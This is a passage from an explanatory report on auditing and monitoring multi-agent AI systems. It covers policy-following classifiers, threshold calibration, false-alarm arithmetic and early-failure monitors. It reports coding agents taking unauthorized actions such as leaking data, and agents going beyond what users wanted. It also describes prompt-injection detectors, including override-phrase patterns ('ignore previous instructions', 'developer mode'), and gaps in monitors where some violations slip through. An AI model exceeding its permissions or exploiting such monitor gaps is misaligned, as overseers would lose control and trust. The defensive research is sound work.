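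The generic criterion is the most useful comparison for anyone who wants an auditor that uses few tokens. With it, the auditor checks only whether the message contains a serious error of logic or calculation. This achieved more than half of the gain with 2.12 times the tokens of the unaudited team. It also did better than random criteria from the bank, so a specific criterion seems to help only if it fits the message. Criteria that a model wrote for each query, without a reference answer, worked less well than the mined bank and left the fixed-order team below its unaudited score.

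These figures measure whether the team reached the right final answer, not whether each of the auditor's verdicts was right. The researchers did not compare the 18,270 decisions with human labels, so the auditor's recall and false-positive rate are unknown. Recall may well have been low on difficult problems. On the hardest benchmark, the auditor withheld only 6.3% of messages, yet the team got 83% of the answers wrong.

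Task results are an even weaker guide to whether agents follow rules. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI trading agents a set of rules and let them trade with simulated money in live markets for about a month. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 finished with almost the same return (5.74% and 5.77%), but they scored 0.63 and 0.85 for following the rules.

### Giving a model the whole policy

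An organization with a written policy may prefer to give a model the entire text. Older safety classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training, so adding a rule means retraining them. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model in two sizes that reads a policy each time it runs and labels text under that policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, this approach suits nuanced subjects, developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and cases where explanations matter more than speed. Few developers have thousands of labeled messages between agents, so auditing those messages is a natural use for such a model.

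The policy still has to be specific. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing it in four parts: instructions, definitions, descriptions of what does and does not violate the policy, and short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best.

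For the principle "do not state unsupported facts", one definition might be that a fact is supported if a tool result from the current run contains it. "Free cancellation up to 48 hours before arrival" would then violate the policy, while "I have not checked the cancellation terms" would not. The examples should include a message that repeats a false claim to correct it. A planner that writes "the researcher was wrong about free cancellation" is not making the claim, but an auditor can easily miss the difference, as the auditor in the geometry case did.

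Models struggle to apply many rules at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies together and got credit only if it labeled a text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. This measure is harsh because a single error fails the whole text. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy.

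*SafePyramid* (2026) compared showing a model the whole policy with showing it one rule at a time. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 23.6% with the whole policy and 52.4% with separate rules, and the smaller one went from 22.5% to 44.5%. So these models can apply many of the rules individually but have trouble combining them. Splitting the policy made less difference for the strongest general models, though the best of them, GPT-5.5, scored only 54.2% with the whole policy. For a small auditor model, these results are a good argument for using one call per criterion, as in *MASRubric*, despite the cost.

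Letting the model reason before it answers also helps. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers that reason did 3–4% better on custom policies than those that don't, and that limiting them to one sentence of reasoning made them worse. But *LPG* (2026) found that reasoning classifiers were more than ten times slower, which is a problem if every message has to wait for approval.

Another concern in *LPG* is that a model may rely on a general sense of what is unsafe instead of the policy it has been given. A designer can test for this by deleting the rule that a message violates and running the check again. If no other rule covers the message but the model still flags it, the verdict did not come from the policy.

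OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. It built the model to moderate online content, and its technical report describes no test on messages between agents. The ready-made policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) cover products for teenagers. How well these models would judge honesty or privacy among agents is still untested.

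### When principles conflict

Clear principles can still conflict. Suppose the traveler needs a room near the elevator because of a medical condition. "Give other agents the information they need" favors telling the booking agent the reason, while "do not share personal details" favors leaving it out. An auditor that averages its scores for the two principles could give the same middling score to a message that includes the reason and one that omits it, which would hide which principle each message followed.

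In the worst case, no message complies. Zhang and colleagues found frequent tension in OpenAI's Model Spec between the instruction to assume good intentions and the restrictions on risky information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone dangerous, a judge can fault a model either for answering or for refusing. All five of the OpenAI models they tested broke the spec, according to a majority of the judges, on 9.7% of the requests where the models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Conflicting principles are only one cause of such failures, but policy writers can look for rules that need work by examining requests that every model fails and messages on which judges disagree.

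The usual remedy is to decide in advance which principle takes priority. OpenAI's guide recommends stating that priority in the policy. Zhao and colleagues ranked their trading rules in three levels, with hard constraints in the top two and preferences in the third. Compliance with the constraints acts as a gate, so good performance on the preferences can't make up for a broken constraint. The agents also had to state which rules they checked and how they resolved any conflict, and a language-model judge scored those explanations separately from the trades.

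A ranking would also fix the worked example. If matching the cancellation terms on the hotel page were a hard criterion, the researcher's note would fail whatever its satisfaction rate. Citing a source could remain a soft criterion that counts toward the 60%. For the medical condition, the designer might make privacy a hard rule, so that the planner asks for a room near the elevator without giving the reason. Another designer might reasonably allow the reason if the hotel needs it to guarantee the room. The auditor can apply either rule, but someone has to choose one before the messages arrive.

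## From scores to flags: thresholds, false alarms and simple rules

In the sample record for the Lisbon trip, the auditor gave the researcher's note 2 out of 10, and the system flagged scores of 4 or below. A threshold of 1 would have let the note pass, while a threshold of 8 would have caught it but also flagged many notes with nothing much wrong. A designer has to test the auditor on messages with trusted labels to find a sensible threshold.

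### A test on 1,000 messages

Gosmar and Dahl tested their Sentinel on 1,000 messages that a language model had written for the purpose. Half were attacks of five kinds and half were harmless. The harmless messages were deliberately hard to classify and included authorized data exports, ordinary itinerary changes and messages that quoted an attack to discuss it.

The Sentinel has three detectors. The simplest is a set of four regular expressions (text patterns that a program can search for). One matches "ignore", "forget" or "disregard" followed closely by "rule", "instruction" or "previous". Another detector checks each sender's behavior within a conversation, regardless of what the messages mean. It flags bursts of more than eight messages in ten seconds, phrases that a sender keeps repeating, and messages far longer than the sender's usual ones.

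The third detector is a small open language model. It reads each message along with its conversation and gives a risk score from 0 to 1 for each kind of attack. Higher scores are worse, unlike in the Lisbon record. The model flags a message if the risk of prompt injection is at least 0.70 or any other risk is at least 0.50. Gosmar and Dahl fixed these thresholds before the test.

On its own, their main model, Gemma 4 12B, caught 419 of the 500 attacks (a recall of 0.838) and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages (a false-positive rate of 0.114), for an F1 of 0.859. Results varied a lot by type of attack.

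| Attack | Caught by Gemma | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (leaking private data) | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Identity attack (posing as another agent) | 44 of 50 | 88% |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Hallucination | 68 of 100 | 68% |

Hallucination, the weakest category, matters most for the Lisbon trip. Seventy of its 100 messages were false or unsupported statements, and the other 30 were prompts written to induce made-up content. Gemma had to judge them all from its own knowledge because it could not look anything up during the test. The researcher's note about the Aurora would probably be harder to judge than most of these messages if Gemma did not have the hotel page.

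The four patterns alone did far worse, with a recall of 0.260 and an F1 of 0.382. They caught 130 of the 180 attacks that Gosmar and Dahl had rated easy and none of the 320 medium or hard ones. They also flagged 50 harmless messages that happened to contain the phrases they search for. The test was hard on them, though. An attack's difficulty rating largely depended on whether it contained one of those phrases, and some of the harmless messages were there specifically to trip the patterns. (Gemma also found the harder attacks harder, and its recall fell from 100% on easy ones to 69% on hard ones.)

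Each label came from the instruction that had produced the message, so a message written to be an attack counted as one. To check the labels, two people independently labeled a sample of 100 messages. They agreed with each other on whether a message was an attack in 97 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.87). They also agreed on the exact category in 92. One person matched the original attack labels in 98 cases and the other in 99, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain many of Gemma's misses. The check is weaker evidence about Gemma's false alarms, because only 15 of the 100 messages were harmless.

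On a laptop, Gemma took about 9.5 seconds to inspect each message, and the second model, Qwen3 8B, took about 5.6. At Gemma's speed, holding each message until it was checked would add 28 seconds to the Lisbon trip and about eight minutes to a run of 50 messages. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that this is fast enough for an auditor that only monitors messages but too slow for one that holds them for inspection.

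The study has other limits. A language model may find attacks by another language model easier to recognize than attacks by people. Almost every conversation contained a single message, so the test did not cover agents that work together against the user. All five categories concern security or factual accuracy, so the results don't show how well the auditor would apply a principle such as fairness.

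### A threshold for each model

With the same prompt and thresholds as Gemma, Qwen3 caught only 217 of the 500 attacks, though it flagged just 11 harmless messages. Much of the problem was that Qwen3 recognized attacks but gave them lower scores than Gemma did.

Gosmar and Dahl showed this by calibrating the thresholds, or setting them from labeled examples. They split the messages into two halves and multiplied all the thresholds by the same factor, τ. They chose the τ that gave the best F1 on one half, then applied it unchanged to the other. For Qwen3 the best factor was 0.60, which lowered the threshold for prompt injection from 0.70 to 0.42 and the others from 0.50 to 0.30. A message with an injection risk of 0.45 would have passed before but would now be flagged.

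On the held-out half, calibrating the thresholds raised Qwen3's F1 from 0.562 to 0.798, with no change to the model or its prompt. Recall rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma gained little from calibration (0.876 to 0.885) because its default thresholds already suited it. The F1 gap between the two models narrowed from 0.31 to 0.09. Comparing auditor models at one shared threshold can therefore be badly misleading.

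Calibration can't help if the scores are too coarse. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that sorts agents' unfinished runs into risk levels and warns of likely failure. The researchers looked for a threshold that would raise false alarms on no more than 10% of successful runs. In 25 of 48 trials, the resulting monitor raised no alerts on the test runs. More than 10% of successful runs had reached the highest risk level, so any threshold within the limit had to be above that level. This could easily happen with a judge like the one Dessureault and colleagues tested, which gave nearly all its scores as one of four values.

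A threshold can also go out of date. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect made-up citations. Rewording the prompt moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the models. Hosted models drifted even with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Gemma, run from a fixed file on one laptop, gave each of the 1,000 messages in the Sentinel test the same score in two separate runs. Anyone who uses a hosted model should keep a set of labeled messages and rescore it after every change to the prompt or the model, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed.

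### Combining rules with a model

Rules take almost no compute to run, which makes them an attractive addition to a language model. Gosmar and Dahl compared four ways of adding them. The table shows how many of the 500 attacks each one caught and how many of the 500 harmless messages it flagged.

| Method | Gemma: attacks caught | Gemma: harmless flagged | Qwen3: attacks caught | Qwen3: harmless flagged |
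|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any detector flags | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Rules and model both flag | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Two of the three detectors flag | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

If any one detector can flag a message, the combined system has every detector's false alarms. Adding the other detectors to Gemma produced 27 more false alarms and caught no more attacks, because Gemma had already caught every attack that the rules could find. Qwen3 flagged so few messages at its default thresholds that the rules and the behavioral check caught 59 attacks it had missed, but they also added 47 false alarms. Calibrating Qwen3 worked better because it raised recall by more and the false-positive rate by less.

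Requiring the detectors to agree has the opposite problem. The rules miss every medium and hard attack, so a system that raises a flag only when the rules also do will miss them too. A majority vote among the three detectors fails for a similar reason, because two weak detectors can outvote a good one.

In the cascade, only two of the four patterns could flag a message on their own. One matches requests for specific sensitive files, such as stored passwords, and the other matches attempts to switch an agent into a "developer mode" or bypass its safety rules. Gosmar and Dahl picked these two by reading the patterns, before they counted results. The model judged all other messages. With Gemma, the cascade gave the same totals as the model alone and needed 89 fewer model calls out of 1,000.

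The cascade did no harm because it left out the two patterns that match common words such as "password" and "ignore". But at least 12 of the 89 messages that the remaining two patterns flagged were harmless, because with Qwen3 the cascade flagged 12 more harmless messages than the model did alone. Those errors don't show up in Gemma's totals because Gemma flagged the same messages on its own. Adding a rule to a more accurate model might well increase its false alarms.

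*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage imprecise rules can do. It tests detectors on 108 runs in which a coding agent did something unauthorized, such as leaking data, and 108 matching clean runs. The results below count whole runs, not single messages.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 847 patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% |
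| Cascade of the two | 75.9% | 44.4% |

This cascade did worse than the language model on both measures. Its patterns could clear a step as well as flag it, and only the steps they left uncertain went to the model. The patterns could therefore raise false alarms that the model never checked, and clear violations that it would have caught. In Gosmar and Dahl's cascade, the rules could flag a message but not clear one.

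Rules work better when they compare a claim with evidence than when they search for suspicious words. Kim and colleagues built a program that looks up each citation in bibliographic databases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the program caught 99% of made-up citations and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. Sonnet alone caught 91.6% and flagged 16.1%. Kim and colleagues treat the program's results as an upper bound because they developed it alongside the test. For the Lisbon trip, a similar rule might check whether "€180" appears on the hotel page.

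Even lookups can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues simply gave Sonnet the lookup program as a tool, it wrongly flagged 43% of genuine citations, about 3.4 times as many as without the tool. It tended to treat one failed search as proof that a paper did not exist, although every database has gaps. For the same reason, an auditor that can't find the Aurora's terms on one page should return "cannot tell".

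The main test made little use of the behavioral check, so Gosmar and Dahl tried it on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile conversations but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones. All 25 contained legitimate repeated questions. The patterns caught 23 hostile conversations with no false alarms, including the ten that the behavioral check missed. Together, the two methods caught all 50 hostile conversations and flagged the same 25 harmless ones.

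In the Lisbon case, a planner that asked the researcher three times about cancellation terms could look like an attacker probing for a weakness. Gosmar and Dahl suggest using the behavioral check as a signal for the model or the coordinator rather than as a final decision. They did not run the language model on these conversations, so we don't know whether it would have distinguished the harmless questions from the hostile ones.

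### When violations are rare

Violations should be much rarer in ordinary use than in the Sentinel test. Suppose 1% of messages break a principle and an auditor performs as Gemma did in the test. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are violations and 9,900 are acceptable.

- The auditor catches 0.838 × 100, or about 84 violations.
- It also flags 0.114 × 9,900, or about 1,129 acceptable messages.
- Precision is 84 / (84 + 1,129), or about 7%.

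In the test itself, precision was 88%. In general, if π is the share of messages that are violations, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

The false-positive rate matters so much here because it applies to the negative cases, which are the larger group. Even perfect recall would raise this auditor's precision only from 7% to 8%. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 11.4% to about 0.85%.

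Other tests show the same effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of citations are made up, only about 16% of flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise independent checker, would be correct. For code agents, Felicia and colleagues assume that 8.1% of runs contain a violation. At that rate, 60% of their language model's flags would be correct, compared with only 8.9% of flags from the 847 patterns, which is barely better than flagging runs at random.

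Rarity also changes which threshold is best. Qwen3's calibrated thresholds had a higher F1 than the defaults on a test set that was about half attacks. If only 1% of messages were attacks, the same recall and false-positive rates would give an F1 of about 0.24 with the calibrated thresholds and 0.26 with the defaults. That difference is too small to trust, since it depends on ten false alarms with the calibrated thresholds and four with the defaults, but the large gain from calibration disappears. A designer should therefore choose the threshold using the share of violations expected in real traffic. For most ethical principles that share is unknown, and someone would have to estimate it by labeling a random sample of messages.

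Rechecking everything that the first check flags can lower the false-positive rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed system that does this for a coding agent's actions, such as running a command, rather than its messages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again and reasons before it decides. The system has since become the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

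The second look cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. But it also cleared some actions that the first stage had correctly flagged, and the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

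The table applies the precision formula to Gemma's results and to the combined results of Anthropic's two stages. The two systems were used for different tasks, so the table shows the effect of the false-positive rate, not which model is better.

| Share of violations | Precision with Gemma's rates (recall 83.8%, false positives 11.4%) | Precision with Anthropic's rates (recall 83%, false positives 0.4%) |
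|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 45% | 96% |
| 1% | 7% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 17% |

### Many messages, many chances for a false alarm

An auditor that checks every message has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single run. Suppose its false-positive rate is 2% and its errors are independent. The chance that it correctly passes all 50 messages in a harmless run is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. For the three messages of the Lisbon trip, it would be about 6%. To keep the risk for the 50-message run at 5%, the false-positive rate per message would have to be about 0.1%.

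Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the traveler works in computer security, the word "password" might set off false alarms in many messages of the same run, while most other runs have none. This clustering means fewer runs have a false alarm than the calculation predicts, but the affected runs have several.

A designer can avoid the assumption of independence by counting whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes a set of successful runs and records the most suspicious score from each. If the system flags a run as soon as one score passes the threshold, this highest score alone determines whether the run is flagged. The designer can then choose a threshold that few successful runs reach, however long they are and however their errors cluster.

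Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the same idea with a simple correction for the limited number of runs. If *k* of *n* harmless runs cross the threshold, the designer checks that

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable share of harmless runs with a false alarm. With 99 harmless runs and a limit of 10%, up to nine of them may cross the threshold. The limit holds on average, and only if future runs resemble the ones in the sample. A designer who wants more certainty needs more data. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, 95% confidence that the true rate is within 10% requires at least 29 harmless runs, and a limit of 1% requires 299. With fewer, their method sets the threshold at infinity and never flags anything.

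Sadhuka and colleagues found that making the scores accurate as probabilities, so that 30% of the runs given a 30% chance of success do succeed, does not control false alarms. This kind of accuracy describes how often runs with a given score succeed, not how many successful runs will receive a low score at some point. In one test on trivia questions, they flagged a run whenever a model's estimate of success fell below 0.4, hoping to keep false alarms to 40% of successful runs, but the rule flagged 60% of them.

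A threshold set to limit false alarms can miss many failures. In the same test, a single threshold chosen from whole runs flagged 12% of successful runs but caught only 36% of the failures. Sadhuka and colleagues' full method, which learns from the entire sequence of scores, caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of successful runs. Schirmer and colleagues later found the single threshold competitive with that method on math problems and on conversations with harmful content.

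Score quality mattered more in the harmful conversations. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when a model trained for that exact task did the scoring, but fewer than 80% when a general safety model scored a different set of conversations. These conversations were between people and chatbots, but there is little other evidence on thresholds for anything beyond factual errors and security.

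### What a false alarm costs

Whether 7% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. The auditor then raises about 13 or 14 false alarms for each violation it catches. If dismissing a false alarm takes €2 worth of a person's time, each catch costs about €27 in wasted checks, which is worth it if the catch prevents a €540 mistake. But if every flag cancels the booking, the auditor does more harm than good.

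If a score is a reliable probability, the best threshold follows from the two costs. Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a missed violation costs *M*, and *p* is the probability that a message is a violation. Flagging it is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With costs of €2 and €540, the system should flag any message with more than about a 0.4% chance of being a violation. If a false alarm cost €100, the threshold would be about 16%. (This assumes that a flag always prevents the harm and that reviewers have time to check every flag.)

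When Anthropic's system for coding agents blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The system stops the agent and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Without this arrangement, even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be a problem, because any wrong block could end the session. If errors were independent, a session of 50 harmless checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block.

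A message auditor can use the same approach by giving each response its own threshold. If the note about the Aurora scores as slightly suspicious, the researcher could reread the hotel page, which takes a few seconds. A higher score could pause the payment, and only a very high one should cut the researcher off from the team.

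## Judging a run before it is finished

When the auditor receives the researcher's note about the Hotel Aurora, nobody has paid yet, and the planner might still check the hotel page and correct the note in its next message. The auditor has only the prefix, so it can't know how the run will end.

An odd message can be harmless. *AgentForesight*, by Zhang and colleagues, trains an auditor to judge unfinished runs. One of the auditor's false alarms came in a math run, after a checking agent repeated a tool's message that the answer was wrong (13 instead of 11). In its next turn, the agent reworked the problem and got 11, and the run succeeded.

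Waiting one more turn would have avoided that mistake, but a failing run continues while the auditor waits. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and Wu, 2026) studied a team of three agents. In failed runs that triggered an automatic warning, the agents used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning. In the Lisbon case, an auditor that waited for two more messages after the researcher's note would flag the note after the payment.

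Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, let the user set this balance with a number α between 0 and 1. Their monitor learns when to raise an alert by maximizing

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay)

A high α favors waiting for more evidence. A team of agents that can spend money should probably have a lower α than one that only drafts itineraries.

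### Continue or alarm

Zhang and colleagues call their version of the task online auditing. They write a run as a sequence of turns, τ = (*t*<sub>0</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>N−1</sub>), and each turn records which agent acted, what it did and what it wrote. After turn *k*, the auditor reads τ<sub>0:k</sub>, the run up to and including that turn, and gives one of two verdicts:

- continue
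- alarm, with the number of the step that went wrong (from 0 to *k*) and the agent responsible

The auditor can name an earlier step. It might read the planner's itinerary and only then realize that the researcher's note was wrong.

The correct step to name is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned failure into success. In symbols, it is

*k*<sup>∗</sup> = min { *k* : Ω(τ<sub>0:k−1</sub> ⊕ *t̃* ⊕ *τ̃*) = 1 for some *t̃* and *τ̃* }

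Here *t̃* is a correct turn that replaces turn *k*, and *τ̃* is a continuation that the agents could produce from there. The symbol ⊕ joins the parts, and Ω is 1 if the run succeeds. If success in Lisbon means a booking that the traveler can cancel for free, the decisive error is the researcher's note, and the itinerary repeats the mistake later.

The formula is less strict than the definition in words. Read literally, it could pick step 0, because a more pointed opening question from the planner might also have led to a good booking, even though the original question contained no mistake. In practice, the labels for natural failures avoid this problem because they also require the step to contain a real error.

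### How the labeled runs were made

The dataset contains 2,272 runs, of which 1,158 succeeded and 1,114 failed. Most come from pairs of agents, such as a programmer and a tester or a manager and a web searcher, and the average run has 11.5 turns. The tasks are math problems, short programs and research questions.

Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run only if it had the right answer and no tool errors, and if GPT-5.4 judged that every turn served its stated goal. They created about two-thirds of the failures by replacing one turn in such a run with a faulty one, and kept the altered run only if it failed. They therefore know where the error is in these runs. In one coding example, the program passed every test, but the altered tester reported a nonexistent bug and rejected the program.

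The other failures happened naturally, so the researchers had to find the decisive error in each. Five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed steps that might contain it. Three more calls checked whether each proposed step existed, contained a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest such error. A step was labeled only if at least two of the three checks confirmed all four points. In one of these runs, the task was to find the location of the hotel where Bill Cosby recorded his third album. The search agent returned the hotel's name instead, and the manager passed it on as the final answer.

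The paper calls these labels a consensus among several judges, but every judge is the same model. Repeated calls can remove random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes every time. The judges had the full run and the correct answer, which makes their task much easier than the auditor's. The procedure includes no human check.

### Training for what, where and who

The auditor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The first stage of training used two prompts from each failed run. One stopped just before the decisive error, where the correct verdict was "continue", and the other included the error, where it was "alarm". Because the prompts differed by a single turn, the model had to learn what made that turn a mistake. Training raised the probability of the correct verdict relative to the incorrect one.

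The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight verdicts for each prompt, and a formula rewarded each one for what it contained, where it placed the error and whom it blamed. The "what" part was a format check, with a penalty for malformed verdicts. A correct "continue" earned 1, while confusing a safe prefix with an unsafe one cost 1. A correct alarm earned

*w*<sub>s</sub> × exp(−(*k̂* − *k*<sup>∗</sup>)² / 2σ²) + *w*<sub>a</sub> × *r*<sub>agent</sub>

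where *k̂* is the step that the auditor named and the two weights add up to 1. The first term is the reward for "where". It is largest for the exact step and shrinks with distance. If σ were 1, a verdict one step off would earn 61% of this credit and a verdict two steps off 14%. The second term, for "who", gives full credit for the right agent and partial credit for the wrong one.

### What the trained auditor achieved

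The test used 169 safe runs and 163 failed runs that the auditor had not seen in training. The main measure, exact-step F1, combines the share of failed runs in which the auditor identifies the decisive step with the share of all its alarms that correctly identify that step. The trained auditor raised 129 alarms and identified the decisive step in 97 of the 163 failed runs, for an F1 of 66.4 out of 100.

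| Auditor | Exact-step F1 | Safe runs with a false alarm | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 66.4 | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6 | 43.2% | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 67.9% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 85.8% | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5 | 68.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 21.1 | 46.2% | 2.3 |

The auditor checks every turn, so if errors are independent, a 43.2% rate for a whole run of average length corresponds to only about 5% per check.

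Most of the gain in F1 seems to come from labeled examples of the same kind of run. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model only to imitate correct verdicts, its F1 reached 61.0, but it raised false alarms in 37.9% of safe runs. The two-stage method's main advantage was therefore fewer false alarms.

The 2.4% rate may not hold in ordinary use. The filters were meant to remove successful runs in which an agent made a mistake and recovered, but agents in real teams often do this. Three of the auditor's four false alarms occurred in math runs where a checker corrected itself, so more such runs would probably produce more false alarms.

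"Exact" also describes the step the auditor names, not when it raises the alarm. For each auditor, the table below covers only the failed runs in which it raised an alarm.

| Time of the alarm | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive error | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Immediately after it | 40.0% | 47.9% |
| One turn later | 35.2% | 15.5% |
| More than one turn later | 22.4% | 6.3% |

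If the alarm must come immediately and identify the right step, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeds in 41% of failed runs and the trained auditor in only 29%. If the alarm can come one turn late, the rates are almost equal, at 51% and 50%, and the trained auditor raises far fewer false alarms. In the Lisbon example, an alarm one turn late would come after the planner's itinerary but could still stop the payment.

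Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the alarms helped. They rewound each failed run to the step the auditor had named, gave the responsible agent the auditor's explanation and let the team continue. This rescued 107 of the 163 runs with the trained auditor, 98 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 with GPT-4.1. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without any explanation, but the experiment did not test this. It also left out successful runs, which a false alarm could damage.

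### Other runs and newer models

A separate benchmark, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and decisive step labeled. None of these runs appeared in the auditor's training. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained auditor identified the decisive step in 57.7% of runs and the responsible agent in 73.1%, compared with 38.1% and 66.7% for GPT-4.1.

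Those percentages match 15 out of 26 runs for the trained auditor and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, so they may count only the runs in which each auditor raised an alarm. If so, the two found about the same number of decisive errors, and the trained auditor did better because fewer of its alarms named the wrong step. Who&When has no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms on them.

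The general models in these tests were not the strongest available from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and newer ones exist. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested four other general models alongside its own trained auditor. The task was easier because the models only had to predict whether a run would fail, not identify the step that caused the failure.

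| Auditor | Accuracy on the *AgentForesight* runs | Accuracy on the *StepShield* runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dream2Discern (8B) | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| AgentForesight-7B | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 68.7% | 85.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66.0% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 65.7% |

Given only prefixes of the runs, GPT-5.4 did worse than a rule that always predicted success, which would have been right for 51% of them. The researchers had relied on the same model to label where the error occurred in the natural failures, but for that task they gave it the whole run and the correct answer.

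The *StepShield* runs, from Felicia and colleagues, contain unauthorized actions by coding agents rather than failed tasks. All four general models did better on them, and Claude nearly matched the specialist model trained for that benchmark. Recognizing a forbidden action may be easier than predicting that a plausible step in a math problem will lead to a wrong answer. That would help auditors that apply written principles, though these runs cover only security violations.

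### Learning from outcomes alone

*PrefixGuard* learns only from whether each training run succeeded, which avoids the laborious task of finding the decisive error in each one. It monitors agents that browse the web, serve customers or work at a command line. A fixed program extracts details such as the action, the tool and the result from each step. A small neural network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and another updates a compact memory of the run. The monitor uses that memory to estimate the probability that the run will fail within the next *H* steps. It makes no language-model calls while the agent works.

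In training, a prefix counts as risky if the run failed and at most *H* steps remained. With *H* = 3, a prefix that stops ten steps before the end of a failed run counts as safe, even if it already contains the fatal mistake. A short horizon *H* therefore trains the monitor to recognize runs that are about to end badly rather than the original error.

The monitor's performance depends heavily on *H*. On web-browsing tasks, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the monitor with *H* = 3 caught 51% of failures. Averaged over all failures, with misses counted as zero, only 3.5% of the run remained when the alarm came. With no limit on *H*, the monitor caught 66% of failures, and the average rose to 40%.

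*PrefixGuard* also builds a small state diagram from the event types, because a risk estimate doesn't identify the bad message. A person can use the diagram to see where a failed run departed from a successful one. In one phone-support case, the failing agent repeated repairs but never made the change to the phone's network mode that the successful agent made.

A monitor like this can also look better than it is by learning which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate as a risk score has an AUROC of 0.90, where AUROC is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score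 than a successful one. Within each task, its AUROC is only 0.50, the same as guessing, because every attempt gets the same score.

Early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when they compared attempts at the same task by the same model. Stopping runs early became worthwhile at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

This criticism is serious for *PrefixGuard*, because every task in its test also appears in its training data. It applies less to *AgentForesight*, because knowing that a task is hard doesn't show which step went wrong.

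### A failed task is not a broken principle

Both approaches define trouble as task failure. If an agent leaks the traveler's passport number but the team books the right hotel, the run has no decisive error by this definition, and an auditor trained on such labels would learn to answer "continue".

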